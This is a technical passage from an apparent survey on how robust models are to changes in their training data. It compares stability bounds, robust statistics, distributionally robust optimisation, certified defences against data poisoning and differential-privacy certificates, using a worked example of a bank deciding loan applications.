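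They had noticed that deleting a training image changes a neural network's loss very unevenly across test images. On CIFAR-10, they used influence functions to estimate how deleting one training image changes the loss on each test image, for a network with all but the last layer pretrained. Deleting a plane changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats. The largest change for any pair of training and test images was 3.05, about 150 times the largest average change over test images for any training image, which was 0.02. A linear model showed no such pattern between classes.

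For penalised learning with a linear model, uniform stability is proportional to R²/(λn), where R is the greatest possible length of an input vector. The pairwise bound is proportional to ‖x_i‖‖x‖/(λn), with the same constant, where x_i is the deleted record's input vector and x is the applicant's. If R is 10, ‖x_i‖ is 2 and ‖x‖ is 1, the pairwise bound is 50 times smaller than the uniform one.

Deng and colleagues wanted this mainly for a better bound on the generalisation gap. Their theorem replaces the largest β over all pairs with the largest average of β over test points, and the bound still depends only logarithmically on the chance of failure. However, the theorem holds only for sufficiently large samples, and the bound includes the largest possible loss, which they say is typically very large for neural networks.

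In the tree, the pairwise bound on how much relabelling one example can change an applicant's score is 0 when the example and the applicant are in different leaves, and 0.01 when they share one. The applicant can learn from this bound which records could affect the score, which isn't possible with uniform stability. But β must still cover every dataset, including those with evenly split labels, so the bound is the same 0.01 for an applicant in the 53–47 leaf and one in the 90–10 leaf.

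## Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimisation

Stability theory changes one training example at a time. Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) allow a sizeable share of the data to be wrong, and both plan for the worst case. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace most of the differences between the two fields to when the data go wrong. If some of the bank's records are false, the damage comes before the bank fits its model, and robust statistics tries to undo it. If the records are accurate but next year's applicants are different, the change comes after the bank has fitted its model, and DRO tries to prepare for it. (DRO also covers the ordinary risk that a small sample doesn't represent its population.)

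### Min-max and min-min

Ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Both fields replace the training distribution with a whole set of distributions. DRO solves

min over θ of [ max over Q in B(P̂) of E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)] ],

while robust statistics, as Blanchet and colleagues describe it, solves

min over θ of [ min over Q in R(P̂) of E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)] ].

- θ stands for the model's parameters, ξ for one example (an input with its label), and ℓ(θ, ξ) for the model's loss on that example.
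- P̂ is the training distribution, which gives each of the n training examples a probability of 1/n.
- Q is some other distribution, and E_Q is the average under it.
- B(P̂) is the ambiguity set, which contains the distributions that the model might meet in use.
- R(P̂) is the rectification set, which contains the distributions that the data might have had before the corruption.

In the min-max problem, the bank chooses θ before the adversary picks the worst Q. The adversary moves first in the min-min problem, so the bank can examine the corrupted data and choose the correction that fits best. Blanchet and colleagues therefore call DRO pessimistic and robust statistics optimistic.

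The two approaches can give very different answers on the same data. Suppose five applicants have recorded incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 6,000 thousand dollars, and the bank wants to summarise them with one number θ, using squared error as the loss. Let B and R both consist of all weightings of the five records that give no record more than a quarter of the total weight. The most extreme weightings give one record no weight and the other four a quarter each.

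| Method | Record with no weight | Estimate (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | None | 1,228 |
| Min-min | 6,000 | 35 |
| Min-max | 50 | 1,522.5 |

The min-min method drops the 6,000 because the other four records then fit together well. In the min-max problem, the adversary drops whichever record is closest to θ, which leaves more weight on the 6,000. We can't tell from the five records alone whether that income is a mistake. If it is a typing error for 60, the true average is 40 and the min-min estimate of 35 is close. If it belongs to a real millionaire, and next year's applicants may include a few more, 35 is badly wrong.

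Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, argue that DRO is cautious because it usually makes no assumptions about the clean distribution. If any distribution is possible, nobody can tell a planted outlier from a genuine rare case. A bank that knew the shape of the income distribution, but not its centre, could rule out most extreme possibilities. Chan and colleagues proved that for a common family of such shapes, the right DRO set is never wider than a confidence interval built from a classical robust estimator. They use DRO for data that an adversary corrupted before training, so whether the error occurs before or after training doesn't strictly determine which method to use.

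A repair can also move outliers instead of dropping them. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that moves records, with a penalty that rises more and more slowly with distance. Moving one record a long way then adds a smaller penalty than moving many records a short way, so the method pulls in the outliers and leaves the rest alone. With a penalty that rises faster and faster with distance, the method shifted every record a little and fitted the wrong line. On prices of financial options, the first version reduced the average percentage error by 6.3% compared with standard methods.

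### Contamination and the breakdown point

Robust statisticians have to specify what an adversary may do to the data. In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, now known as Huber contamination, the data come from

(1 − ε)P + εH,

where P is the clean distribution and H is completely arbitrary. Each record is clean with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from H. The adversary can add bad records but can't pick out good ones to remove.

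Later models allow the adversary more changes. Under total variation contamination, the adversary can move a share ε of the probability in P anywhere. Under adaptive contamination, the adversary sees the sample before choosing up to εn examples to replace. Adaptive contamination allows the same changes as a pointwise certificate with a budget of εn replacements, but statisticians use it to bound the error of an estimate.

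The breakdown point is the smallest share of the records in a dataset that an adversary must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. For example, incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 have a mean and median of 40. Replacing the 60 with 6,000 raises the mean to 1,228 but leaves the median at 40. Replacing one record is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/n for n records. Replacing two of the five records can't move the median outside the range from 20 to 60, but replacing three can move it anywhere. In large samples, the median's breakdown point is about one half, which *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) gives as the highest value one can expect. Beyond one half, the false records outnumber the true ones and could be mistaken for the real data.

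However, an estimate can move a long way without breaking down. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, therefore ask how many observations an adversary must change to move an estimate by a given amount η. Their threshold breakdown point is that number divided by n, and the classical breakdown point is the limit as η goes to infinity. For the five incomes, the largest possible movements are as follows:

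| Records replaced | Largest change in the mean | Largest change in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 10 |
| 2 | Unlimited | 20 |
| 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

An adversary can raise the median the most by moving the lowest records far above all the others. Ke and Avella Medina proved that the same attack is the worst for a broad class of estimates of a distribution's centre, which gives an exact formula computable from the sorted data. They also count how many observations would have to change to reverse the conclusion of a statistical test. Because this count varies from sample to sample, they provide a way to estimate its uncertainty.

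The threshold breakdown point is very close to the flip distance. In the two-leaf tree's first leaf, with 53 "approve" labels and 47 "refuse" labels, the estimate is the approval share of 0.53. The prediction changes once the share has dropped by 0.04. If these are the only two possible labels, that takes four relabellings out of 100, so the threshold breakdown point is 4%. Classical robust statistics would not normally cover this leaf, because a share lies between 0 and 1 and can't go to infinity.

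### Five per cent contamination in the leaf

Robust statistics more often asks what the clean data looked like. Suppose that 5% of the labels in the first leaf come from an unknown source. Let p be the approval share among the clean labels and h the share among the contaminated ones. Then

0.53 = 0.95p + 0.05h, so p = (0.53 − 0.05h)/0.95.

Since h can be anything from 0 to 1, p lies between 0.505 and 0.558. If all five contaminated labels are "approve", the clean labels split 48 "approve" to 47 "refuse". If all five are "refuse", the split is 53 to 42. Either way, most of the clean labels are "approve", so the leaf makes the same prediction as it would have with clean data.

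This calculation ignores sampling error, which is about five percentage points for a share estimated from 100 labels. More data would reduce the sampling error, but the contamination interval would stay 0.053 wide. That width is ε/(1 − ε), which matches a general result in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015). If two distributions are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other in total variation, no method can tell them apart when a share ε of the data may be arbitrary.

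The reassuring answer also depends on Huber's assumption that the adversary only adds labels. If the adversary could instead relabel five of the 100 examples, the clean share could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.58, and "refuse" might have been the majority label. The flip distances differ in the same way, since the leaf's prediction withstands six deletions but only three relabellings.

The location of the contamination also matters. Five per cent of the whole training set is ten examples, and the definition does not require them to be spread evenly over the two leaves. If all ten are false approvals in the first leaf, the clean labels there are 43 approvals and 47 refusals, so the applicant should have been refused.

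### Estimating a mean in many dimensions

Records usually contain many numbers, and methods that work well for one number can do badly for a thousand. The obvious approach, taking the median of each number separately, has this problem. Contamination can shift each median by about ε standard deviations, so with d numbers the total shift can be about ε√d. With 5% contamination and 1,000 numbers per record, that is about 1.6 standard deviations, however much data the bank collects.

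The table gives error rates, leaving out constant factors, for clean data that follow a normal distribution with a variance of one in every direction. The error is the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean.

| Method | Squared error | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | Unlimited | Easy |
| Median of each number | d/n + dε² | Easy |
| Tukey's median | d/n + ε² | NP-hard in high dimensions |
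| Filtering | Contamination term does not grow with d | Feasible |

In 1975, John Tukey published a version of the median that scores each point by the smallest share of the data on one side of a plane through it. The median is the point with the highest score. No method can achieve a better error rate, but nobody knows how to compute Tukey's median efficiently for data with many dimensions.

In 2016 two groups of computer scientists found fast methods whose errors grow very little with the dimension or don't grow at all. One of these methods, filtering, relies on the fact that bad data can't shift the mean far without increasing the variance. To shift the mean by Δ, a share ε of the points must lie about Δ/ε away from it, which adds about Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. For example, if 5% of the points shift the mean by 0.5, they must lie about ten units away, and they add about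 5 to a variance that should be 1. The algorithm looks for a direction with too much variance, removes suspicious points along it, and repeats until the variance looks normal, at which point any remaining bad points can't have moved the mean much.

The min-min approach also gives a good estimate here. Blanchet and colleagues describe a min-min estimator that chooses both a mean and a repaired distribution, with the condition that removing a small share of the repaired data hardly changes its mean. For data without heavy tails, the estimator's error is of order ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n), which is the best possible dependence on ε, d and n.

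Until recently, these results mostly assumed that the contaminated share stays well below one half. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, worked out the best possible error all the way up to that limit. With no restriction on the mean, and a standard deviation of σ in each direction, the squared error is of the order of the larger of

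σ²d / (n(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The denominator of the first expression is the number of examples minus twice the number of bad ones, because the adversary can, roughly, use each bad example to cancel a good one. With 490 bad examples out of 1,000, the problem is about as hard as estimating the mean from 20 clean examples. The second expression is the error that remains with unlimited data. Leaving out constants, its square root rises from 0.05σ at 5% contamination to 1.1σ at 49%. When contamination is close to one half, much of the added error therefore comes from the shortage of usable data.

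Other recent work studies the limits on accuracy and computation. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, calls Huber's model quite pessimistic because no method can get arbitrarily close to the truth when a constant share of the data is bad. Milder assumptions can remove this limit. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) considers an adversary who can hide some of the data but can't invent any. Arbitrarily small errors are then possible, but there is strong evidence that any method needs either an enormous amount of time or far more data than the theoretical minimum. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) identifies computational barriers in regression too.

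Researchers have made less progress on measuring the uncertainty of robust estimates. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) is the first systematic study of how to do this in many dimensions without knowing how much of the data is bad. A bank, for example, normally doesn't know how many of its records are false.

### A bound on average test loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, give figures for how much damage an attacker could do to a classifier on particular datasets, which can't be calculated from error rates without constants. The attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's method, and adds up to εn examples. The defender deletes outliers and trains a linear classifier on the rest. One filter deletes points that are too far from the centre of their class, and another does the same but measures distance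 only along the line between the two class centres.

They bound the average loss on new inputs as follows:

1. If the dataset is large enough and the model doesn't overfit, the average loss on new inputs is close to the average loss on the clean training examples.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the losses on the attacker's surviving examples can only increase the total.
3. If the filter deletes few important clean examples, the defender in effect trains on all the clean data plus whatever the attacker gets past the filter. Training minimises exactly this total.
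4. For any parameters θ, the attacker can do no better than to put every added example at the point where the loss is highest. The worst-case loss is therefore at most

min over θ of [average clean loss + ε × the highest loss on any example that passes the filter].

Suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.05, and no example that passes the filter can give it a loss above 1.5. Adding 3% of poisoned data then can't raise the loss above 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095. The formula is a min-max problem, as in DRO, even though the attack comes before training. The analyst plans for an attack that hasn't happened yet, whereas an ordinary robust estimator starts from data that may already be contaminated.

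To compute the bound, an algorithm repeatedly finds the most damaging example for the current model and adjusts the model in response. The examples it finds also form an actual attack, so the analyst gets both an upper and a lower limit on the damage, much as a certificate and an attack bound a flip distance from both sides.

The results vary widely. In the table, an "ideal" filter uses the true class centres, while a "realistic" one estimates them from the poisoned data.

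| Dataset | Filter | Poison added | Test error under the attacks tried | Certified limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | Ideal | 30% | At most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | Ideal | 30% | At most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB film reviews | Ideal | 3% | 23%, up from 12% | No useful limit |
| MNIST 1/7 | Realistic | 30% | 40%, up from 1% | No useful limit |
| Dogfish | Realistic | 30% | 22%, up from 1% | No useful limit |

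The handwritten ones and sevens form two well-separated groups, which leaves an attacker little room between them. The film reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so an attacker can write damaging examples that still look ordinary. The realistic filter fails because the attacker's points pull the estimated class centres towards themselves, so the filter accepts points it should delete. It still protected both image datasets when the attacker added at most 5% poisoned data.

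Steinhardt and colleagues intend the method for comparing defences at the design stage, because computing the bound requires clean data that a bank wouldn't have once an attack had begun. The bound also requires a convex loss, which excludes most neural networks. They study attacks that raise the total error, not attacks on particular individuals.

### Ambiguity sets that reweight the data

DRO instead deals with uncertainty about the data encountered after training. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand. His ambiguity set contained every distribution consistent with those two values, including many implausible ones. Most recent work instead uses distributions that are close to the training data by some measure.

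A divergence-based set keeps the training examples but changes their weights. If example i has weight w_i instead of 1/n, the set contains every weighting for which

(1/n) Σ φ(n·w_i) ≤ δ.

Here φ is a function that penalises weights that are far from uniform, and δ is the size of the set. The adversary shifts weight from examples with low losses to those with high losses.

Suppose a model has ten losses: eight of 0.1, one of 0.6 and one of 1.0. The mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.294. With φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 and δ = 0.02, the worst weighting raises the weight on the loss of 1.0 from 10% to about 15%, and the average loss from 0.24 to 0.299. For this φ, if no weight would go below zero, the worst average is exactly the mean plus √(2δ) times the standard deviation. For other smooth φ, a similar formula holds approximately when δ is small. Divergence-based DRO is therefore close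 to ordinary training with a penalty on uneven losses.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share α of the losses. The worst fifth of the ten losses is 0.6 and 1.0, so CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.8. CVaR equals the worst-case average loss over an ambiguity set in which no example can have more than 1/α times its normal weight. With α = 0.2, the adversary can raise any weight from 10% to 50%, so it puts half the weight on each of the two highest losses. Kuhn and colleagues explain that a large class of risk measures from finance are likewise worst-case averages over some set of distributions.

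This objective can change which model the bank prefers. A second model with a loss of 0.3 on all ten examples has a higher mean loss than the first (0.3 instead of 0.24) but a much lower average loss on the worst fifth (0.3 instead of 0.8). Ordinary training would select the first model and DRO would select the second, although eight of the ten people have a higher loss under the second. In return, no group making up at least a fifth of the data can have an average loss above 0.3, and the bank doesn't have to decide in advance which groups to protect.

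The ambiguity set can also be defined by total variation distance. In the first leaf, "approve" is wrong for 47% of the applicants. If the population shifts by 0.05 in total variation, 5% of the applicants could change from people who deserve approval to people who don't, and "approve" would be wrong for up to 52%. "Refuse" is wrong for 53% before the shift and could be wrong for up to 58% after it. DRO therefore still gives "approve", even though the worst-case error of "approve" is over one half.

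### Ambiguity sets that move the data

A Wasserstein ambiguity set can include distributions with applicants unlike anyone in the records, which reweighting can't produce. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one into the other. A set of radius δ contains every distribution that the adversary can reach by moving the training examples an average distance of at most δ.

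This has a simple effect for some linear models, for example when the score is θ·x, labels can't change, and changing the score by one unit changes the loss by at most one.

1. Moving an input by a distance r changes its score by at most r‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector.
2. The loss on that input then changes by at most r‖θ‖ as well.
3. The average distance is at most δ, so the average loss can't rise by more than δ‖θ‖.

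Blanchet and colleagues cite a proof that the adversary can get as close to this limit as they like, under suitable conditions on the loss. DRO then amounts to minimising

average training loss + δ‖θ‖.

If θ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Statisticians had long penalised large parameters to prevent overfitting, and this result shows that the penalty also protects against shifted inputs. Other choices of distance and loss give other familiar methods, including one version of the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero.

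A similar penalty, using the squared length, made learning uniformly stable in the earlier derivation. A bank that adopts Wasserstein DRO may therefore also get a model that depends less on any single record. This would be a side effect of the penalty, because the DRO guarantee concerns only the average loss of one fitted model when the inputs move.

### When the records are false and the population also shifts

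A bank could easily have both problems, and the standard remedies work against each other. A wrong label often produces a high loss because the model predicts a different one. Robust statistics tends to reduce the influence of such examples, while DRO increases it. If the example with a loss of 1.0 is mislabelled, CVaR at one fifth puts half of its weight on that example.

Chan and colleagues discuss a set of distributions that allows first for sampling error, using a divergence, and then for a share α of corrupted data, using total variation. They show that no smaller set can contain the true distribution with the same reliability. If the loss has no upper limit, even a tiny α makes the worst-case expected loss infinite, because an adversary can move that share of the data to where the loss is arbitrarily large. Avoiding this requires assumptions about the clean distribution.

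*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) addresses the problems of robust statistics and DRO together, and *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) brings generative models into DRO. Blanchet and colleagues describe attempts to make ambiguity sets less conservative by adding domain knowledge, such as which shifts are realistic.

### The same applicant after retraining

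Neither field normally promises that a particular applicant will get the same answer after the bank retrains its model on slightly different records.

A prediction based on a robust statistic can still depend on a single training record. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income is at least the median of five recorded incomes, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The median is 40, so the bank approves an applicant who earns 45. If someone replaces the 20 with 100, the median rises to 50 and the bank refuses her. This happens even though the median has the highest breakdown point one could hope for, and an adversary would have to falsify three of the five records to move it arbitrarily far.

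A bound on the estimation error can sometimes show that altering the training records would not change an applicant's result. If the estimates from the original and the altered records are both within a distance r of the truth, they are within 2r of each other, so an applicant whose score is far enough from the threshold would get the same answer from both. However, most error rates leave out constants, so they don't provide a usable r. They also depend on assumptions about the clean data and usually hold only with high probability.

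DRO does not help the applicant in the first leaf either. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the worst-case errors are 52% for "approve" and 58% for "refuse". After four relabellings, the labels split 49 to 51 and the worst-case errors become 56% and 54%, so DRO picks "refuse". The flip distance is still four because the ambiguity set adds the same five points to both errors, which never changes which one is lower. Doubling the radius would raise both errors by another five points and leave the flip distance the same.

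### Ever smaller subpopulations

A defender of DRO could reply that the guarantee becomes pointwise if the groups are small enough. CVaR at one fifth protects every group that makes up at least a fifth of the data. If the bank keeps reducing that share, it eventually protects groups of one person.

For the ten losses, the worst-fifth average is 0.8 and the worst-tenth average is 1.0. Any smaller share also gives 1.0, because the adversary can already put all the weight on the worst example. In general, as the share shrinks, the DRO objective approaches

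max over examples z of ℓ(A_S, z),

where A_S is the model trained on the dataset S. This is indeed a statement about individuals, since nobody in the data has a higher loss. But the maximum runs over people, with the model fixed. A pointwise certificate does the opposite, covering one person and every model that the bank could get by retraining within the budget.

A low worst-case loss doesn't guarantee a large flip distance. The earlier method that memorises its records and refuses everyone else has zero loss on every training example, so its worst-case loss under DRO over the training data is also zero, however small the groups are. Yet an approved applicant's flip distance is one, since deleting her record makes the method refuse her.

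A large flip distance doesn't guarantee a low loss either. A rule that refuses everybody has the highest possible loss on each applicant who deserves approval, but no change to the training data can alter its answers. The bank can infer an unchanged answer from a low loss only if it also has a limit on how far a few changed records can move the applicant's score. Shrinking the groups in DRO doesn't provide that limit.

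## Whether a guarantee for the whole model protects a single prediction

Uniform stability limits how far a few changed records can move one applicant's score. Suppose that changing one record moves the score by at most β, whatever the dataset. An attacker's k changes can be treated as made one at a time, so together they move the score by at most kβ. The prediction stays the same if kβ is smaller than the margin, or equal to it when a tie leaves the answer unchanged.

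In the 53–47 leaf, the approval share is 0.03 above the threshold, and relabelling one example moves it by 0.01. Dividing 0.03 by 0.01 certifies the prediction against three relabellings. No larger certificate is possible, because a fourth relabelling flips the prediction. In the 90–10 leaf, the same calculation gives 40, and the 41st relabelling flips the prediction. β is the same for both leaves, so the certificates differ only because the margins do.

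The certificate is much looser for deletions. One deletion can lower the approval share of a leaf with m labels by as much as 1/m, which happens when it removes the leaf's only "approve" label. By that bound, three deletions from a leaf of 100 labels could lower the share by 1/100 + 1/99 + 1/98 = 0.0303, just over the margin. The certificate therefore covers only two deletions, although the prediction withstands six.

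The bound is loose because uniform stability has to allow for a leaf with a single "approve" label, which a few deletions cannot produce from a 53–47 leaf. It is enough for β to hold on the datasets that an attacker can reach. Privacy researchers call the largest change that one record can cause, starting from a particular dataset, the local sensitivity. Deletions cannot raise the number of "refuse" labels in this leaf above 47, so deleting an "approve" label from m labels lowers the "approve" share by at most 47/(m(m − 1)). Starting from m = 100, the limits for six such deletions add up to exactly 0.03, and the certificate now covers all six. These local limits are harder to find for neural networks, and Abstract Gradient Training is one way to compute them.

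The conversion also works for penalised learning, where replacing one record moves the parameters by at most 2L/(λn), or 0.02 with 10,000 records, L = 1 and λ = 0.01. If an applicant's input vector has length 1 and their score is 0.31 above a threshold of zero, their prediction is certified against 15 replacements. A stronger penalty would lower β, but it would also shrink the scores towards zero. At the minimum, the gradient of the penalty, which has size λ‖w‖, balances the average gradient of the examples' losses, which has size at most L. So ‖w‖ is at most L/λ, and so is this applicant's margin. Dividing this bound by β gives n/2, so no choice of λ lets this method certify the prediction against replacing more than half the records.

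### What an average leaves open

The step-by-step argument works only if the limit holds for every record and every dataset along the way. Most versions of algorithmic stability are averages, so a method can be very stable by those measures even when each of its predictions depends on a single record.

Nearest-neighbour classification with a single neighbour is an example. Suppose the bank has 10,000 records and swaps a random one for a new one from the same population. The answer for a random new applicant can change only if the old record was her nearest neighbour or the new one becomes it, and the chance of that is about 2 in 10,000. But an attacker who knows the applicant's details can replace one record with a copy of those details and the opposite label. The copy becomes her nearest neighbour, so her flip distance is one, as it is for almost every other applicant.

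Average stability doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker, for two reasons. It averages over ordinary records, while an attacker picks an unusual one. And after the first change, the dataset is no longer a random sample, so an average over random samples doesn't bound the effect of a second change.

A weaker statement follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. If an applicant has a margin of 0.03 and deleting a record from the bank's data moves her score by 0.0001 on average, then at most 0.0001/0.03 of the records, or 33 out of 10,000, can flip her answer when deleted alone. The inequality doesn't identify those records or limit the effect of deleting two records together.

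An average guarantee can cover several changes if they are random. When the bank swaps 20 random records for fresh ones, each intermediate dataset is still a random sample, so the guarantee applies to every swap. If one swap moves the score by 0.0001 on average over samples and applicants, 20 swaps move it by at most 0.002 on average, and the chance that they move it by 0.03 or more is at most 7%. This is useful against clerical accidents, but it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which records to change.

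### The route through privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a whole training method that is strict enough for the step-by-step argument. Its purpose is to stop anyone from working out from a model whether a certain person was in the training data. The method M has to be random, usually because it adds noise during training. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ by one record and every set E of possible outcomes,

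Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. If δ is zero, changing k records multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy.

This becomes a certificate if the bank gives the answer M produces most often over many training runs. Suppose 90% of runs approve the applicant, 10% refuse her, and ε is 0.1. After k insertions or deletions, the share of runs that refuse is at most 0.1 × e^(0.1k). For 16 changes this bound is 49.5%, so most runs still approve her. For 17 changes the bound is 54.7%, so approval is no longer guaranteed and the certificate covers at most 16 changes.

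Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, were the first to use differential privacy to certify individual predictions. Earlier work had used it only for statistical guarantees across a dataset. Their training method takes a random subset of the records at each step and adds normally distributed noise, and they derived a tighter group privacy bound for it than the one-record-at-a-time bound. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, they certified predictions against more than twice as many poisoned examples as methods from 2019 to 2021, including bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation. As with those methods, the certificate applies to the combined prediction over many runs, so a single privately trained model could still give a different prediction.

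Barber and Samworth found that their direct stability bounds were much tighter than those derived from privacy, both for bagging and for ensembles that add noise to the data. With ten corrupted numbers out of 1,000, all between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 20, the bound on the mean squared change is 0.064 when derived from privacy and 0.0003 when derived directly.

The smaller numbers are less useful to the applicant, though, because they average over which records change, while the privacy bounds also cover the worst choice. For example, when each bag holds half the data, the privacy bound limits the squared change in the averaged score to 0.25, which is a change of 0.5. For some methods, deleting one record does move the score by that much, so the privacy bound is tight here for a pointwise certificate.

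### Stability of the answer itself

Hanneke and colleagues define prediction stability for an attacker who chooses which records to change after seeing the applicant and can change many of them. A method is prediction stable at level σ if, for a random training set of n examples and a random test input, there is a probability of at least 1 − σ that no replacement of up to a share η of the examples changes the answer. In other words, at most a share σ of predictions have a flip distance of ηn or less.

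This is still a guarantee about a population, but it counts the individual predictions that can change. If σ is the exact share of unstable predictions, the share of inputs on which a targeted attacker can cause a wrong answer is at least the larger of σ and the ordinary error rate, and at most their sum. For a bank with 5% ordinary error and 8% unstable predictions, such an attacker could cause a wrong answer on between 8% and 13% of applicants.

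Gao and colleagues also proved an exact link between the whole model and single predictions. The average flip distance (counting predictions that are already wrong as zero) equals the sum, over all budgets, of the model's accuracy under an attack with that budget. If a model is 95% accurate with no changes, 80% with one, 40% with two and 0% with three, the average is 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.40 = 2.15. A bank that knew the accuracy at every budget would know how many of its applicants have each flip distance, but it would need certificates to know which applicants they are.

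### Small budgets and fixed shares

Learning theorists usually study how well any method can do against targeted attacks for a given class of rules, such as all linear classifiers. They assume that some rule in the class is always right (the realisable case), and a learner succeeds if, with high probability, its error becomes arbitrarily small given enough data. This is called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning.

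Gao and colleagues proved that if a class is learnable in this sense without an attack, it remains learnable under targeted attacks whose budget b grows more slowly than the number of examples m. The proof splits the data into √(bm) parts and takes a vote, much as Deep Partition Aggregation does. Each part then has √(m/b) examples, and the attacker can reach at most a share √(b/m) of the parts. If the budget is the square root of the number of examples, for instance, both of these improve as the data grow:

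| Training examples | Examples the attacker replaces | Examples per part | Parts the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The vote also yields a certificate for each prediction. If the attacker can't foresee the random seed, the bank can use a simpler method and train on only √(m/b) of its records, chosen at random. With a million records, 100 of them bad, it would train on 100 records, and the chance that any of those is bad is at most 1%. Unlike the vote, this method produces a single rule from the original class, but it doesn't provide certificates.

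The picture changes when the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. For linear classifiers in three dimensions, Gao and colleagues built a case where a targeted attack succeeds against nearly everybody:

1. The inputs lie on two horizontal circles, one above the other. Everyone on the upper circle deserves approval and everyone on the lower circle deserves refusal. The rules in the class are flat planes through the point midway between the circles, each of which approves everyone on one side.
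2. The attacker may relabel 1% of the data and wants the bank to refuse one applicant on the upper circle. He relabels everybody on a short arc around her, about 2.4 degrees long, and everybody on the opposite arc of the lower circle. That is about 0.67% of the data.
3. A tilted plane through the ends of both arcs fits the altered labels perfectly. The altered data look exactly like honest data from a world where the tilted plane is the true rule.
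4. A learner that becomes accurate in every such world has to become accurate in this one, so it learns the arc and refuses the applicant.

A learner that isn't restricted to planes might classify the centre of the arc differently from the rest, so against such a learner the attacker places the arc at a random position around the applicant. Because he can draw a new arc for each applicant, the error under attack approaches 100% as the learner gets more data.

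An attacker who wants to raise the overall error rate has a much harder job than one who targets a single prediction, because they must use one altered dataset for all test points. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that a learner facing such an attacker can keep its error proportional to the corrupted share of the training data.

### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Hanneke and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict the one about the circles. In the realisable case, their learner's error under targeted attack is at most 42ηd, where η is the share of examples the attacker replaces and d is the VC dimension of the class. For planes through a fixed point in three dimensions, d is 3. With 0.1% of the data corrupted, the error is then at most 12.6% on any distribution, including the circles, rather than close to 100%.

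Their learner also votes over separate parts of the data, but the size of each part depends only on η. Suppose the attacker replaces 1,000 of a million examples.

1. The learner makes 7,000 parts of about 143 examples each and trains a model on each part. It uses an algorithm from 1994 whose expected error on clean data is at most d/(N + 1) with N examples, or about 2.1% here.
2. By Markov's inequality, at most 6 × 2.1%, or about 12.5%, of test inputs have more than a sixth of the clean models wrong.
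3. The attacker can reach at most 1,000 of the 7,000 parts, which is less than another sixth.
4. For all other inputs, at most a third of the models are wrong, and the majority is right.

With a hundred million examples there would be 700,000 parts, still of 143 examples each. More data adds voters but doesn't make each one more accurate, so the proof gives no reason for the error to go to zero. The theorem about the circles covers only learners whose error on clean data does go to zero. The attack works once such a learner is accurate enough to learn a pattern as small as the corrupted arc, which a model trained on 143 examples usually can't do.

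The theorems are compatible, and together they leave a bank with two options. It can use a method that keeps improving with more data, but then a targeted attacker who controls a fixed share of the data may eventually be able to flip almost any answer. Or it can decide in advance how large a share to guard against and accept a limit on its accuracy. If it sets that share too low, the guarantee no longer applies, since an attacker who replaces 10,000 examples instead of 1,000 can reach all 7,000 parts.

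No learner can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every class with at least three rules, some distribution forces an error of at least ηd/32 (or 1%, if that is smaller). Their argument uses rare kinds of applicant. Suppose there are 20 such kinds, each making up 0.5% of the population, and that knowing the right answer for one doesn't help with another. Among 10,000 records, about 50 belong to each kind. An attacker with a budget of 100 can relabel all the records of the kind he is targeting, which leaves the learner no way to work out the true label. He can do this to any one of the 20 kinds, which together make up 10% of applicants.

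Against untargeted attacks the achievable error is of order η, so targeting multiplies it by about d. That is tolerable in three dimensions, but for a class with a VC dimension of 100, the upper bound is below 100% only if the attacker controls less than 0.024% of the data. The vote also isn't a linear rule, and a bank that wants a single linear rule has to accept a weaker bound of 20ηd³.

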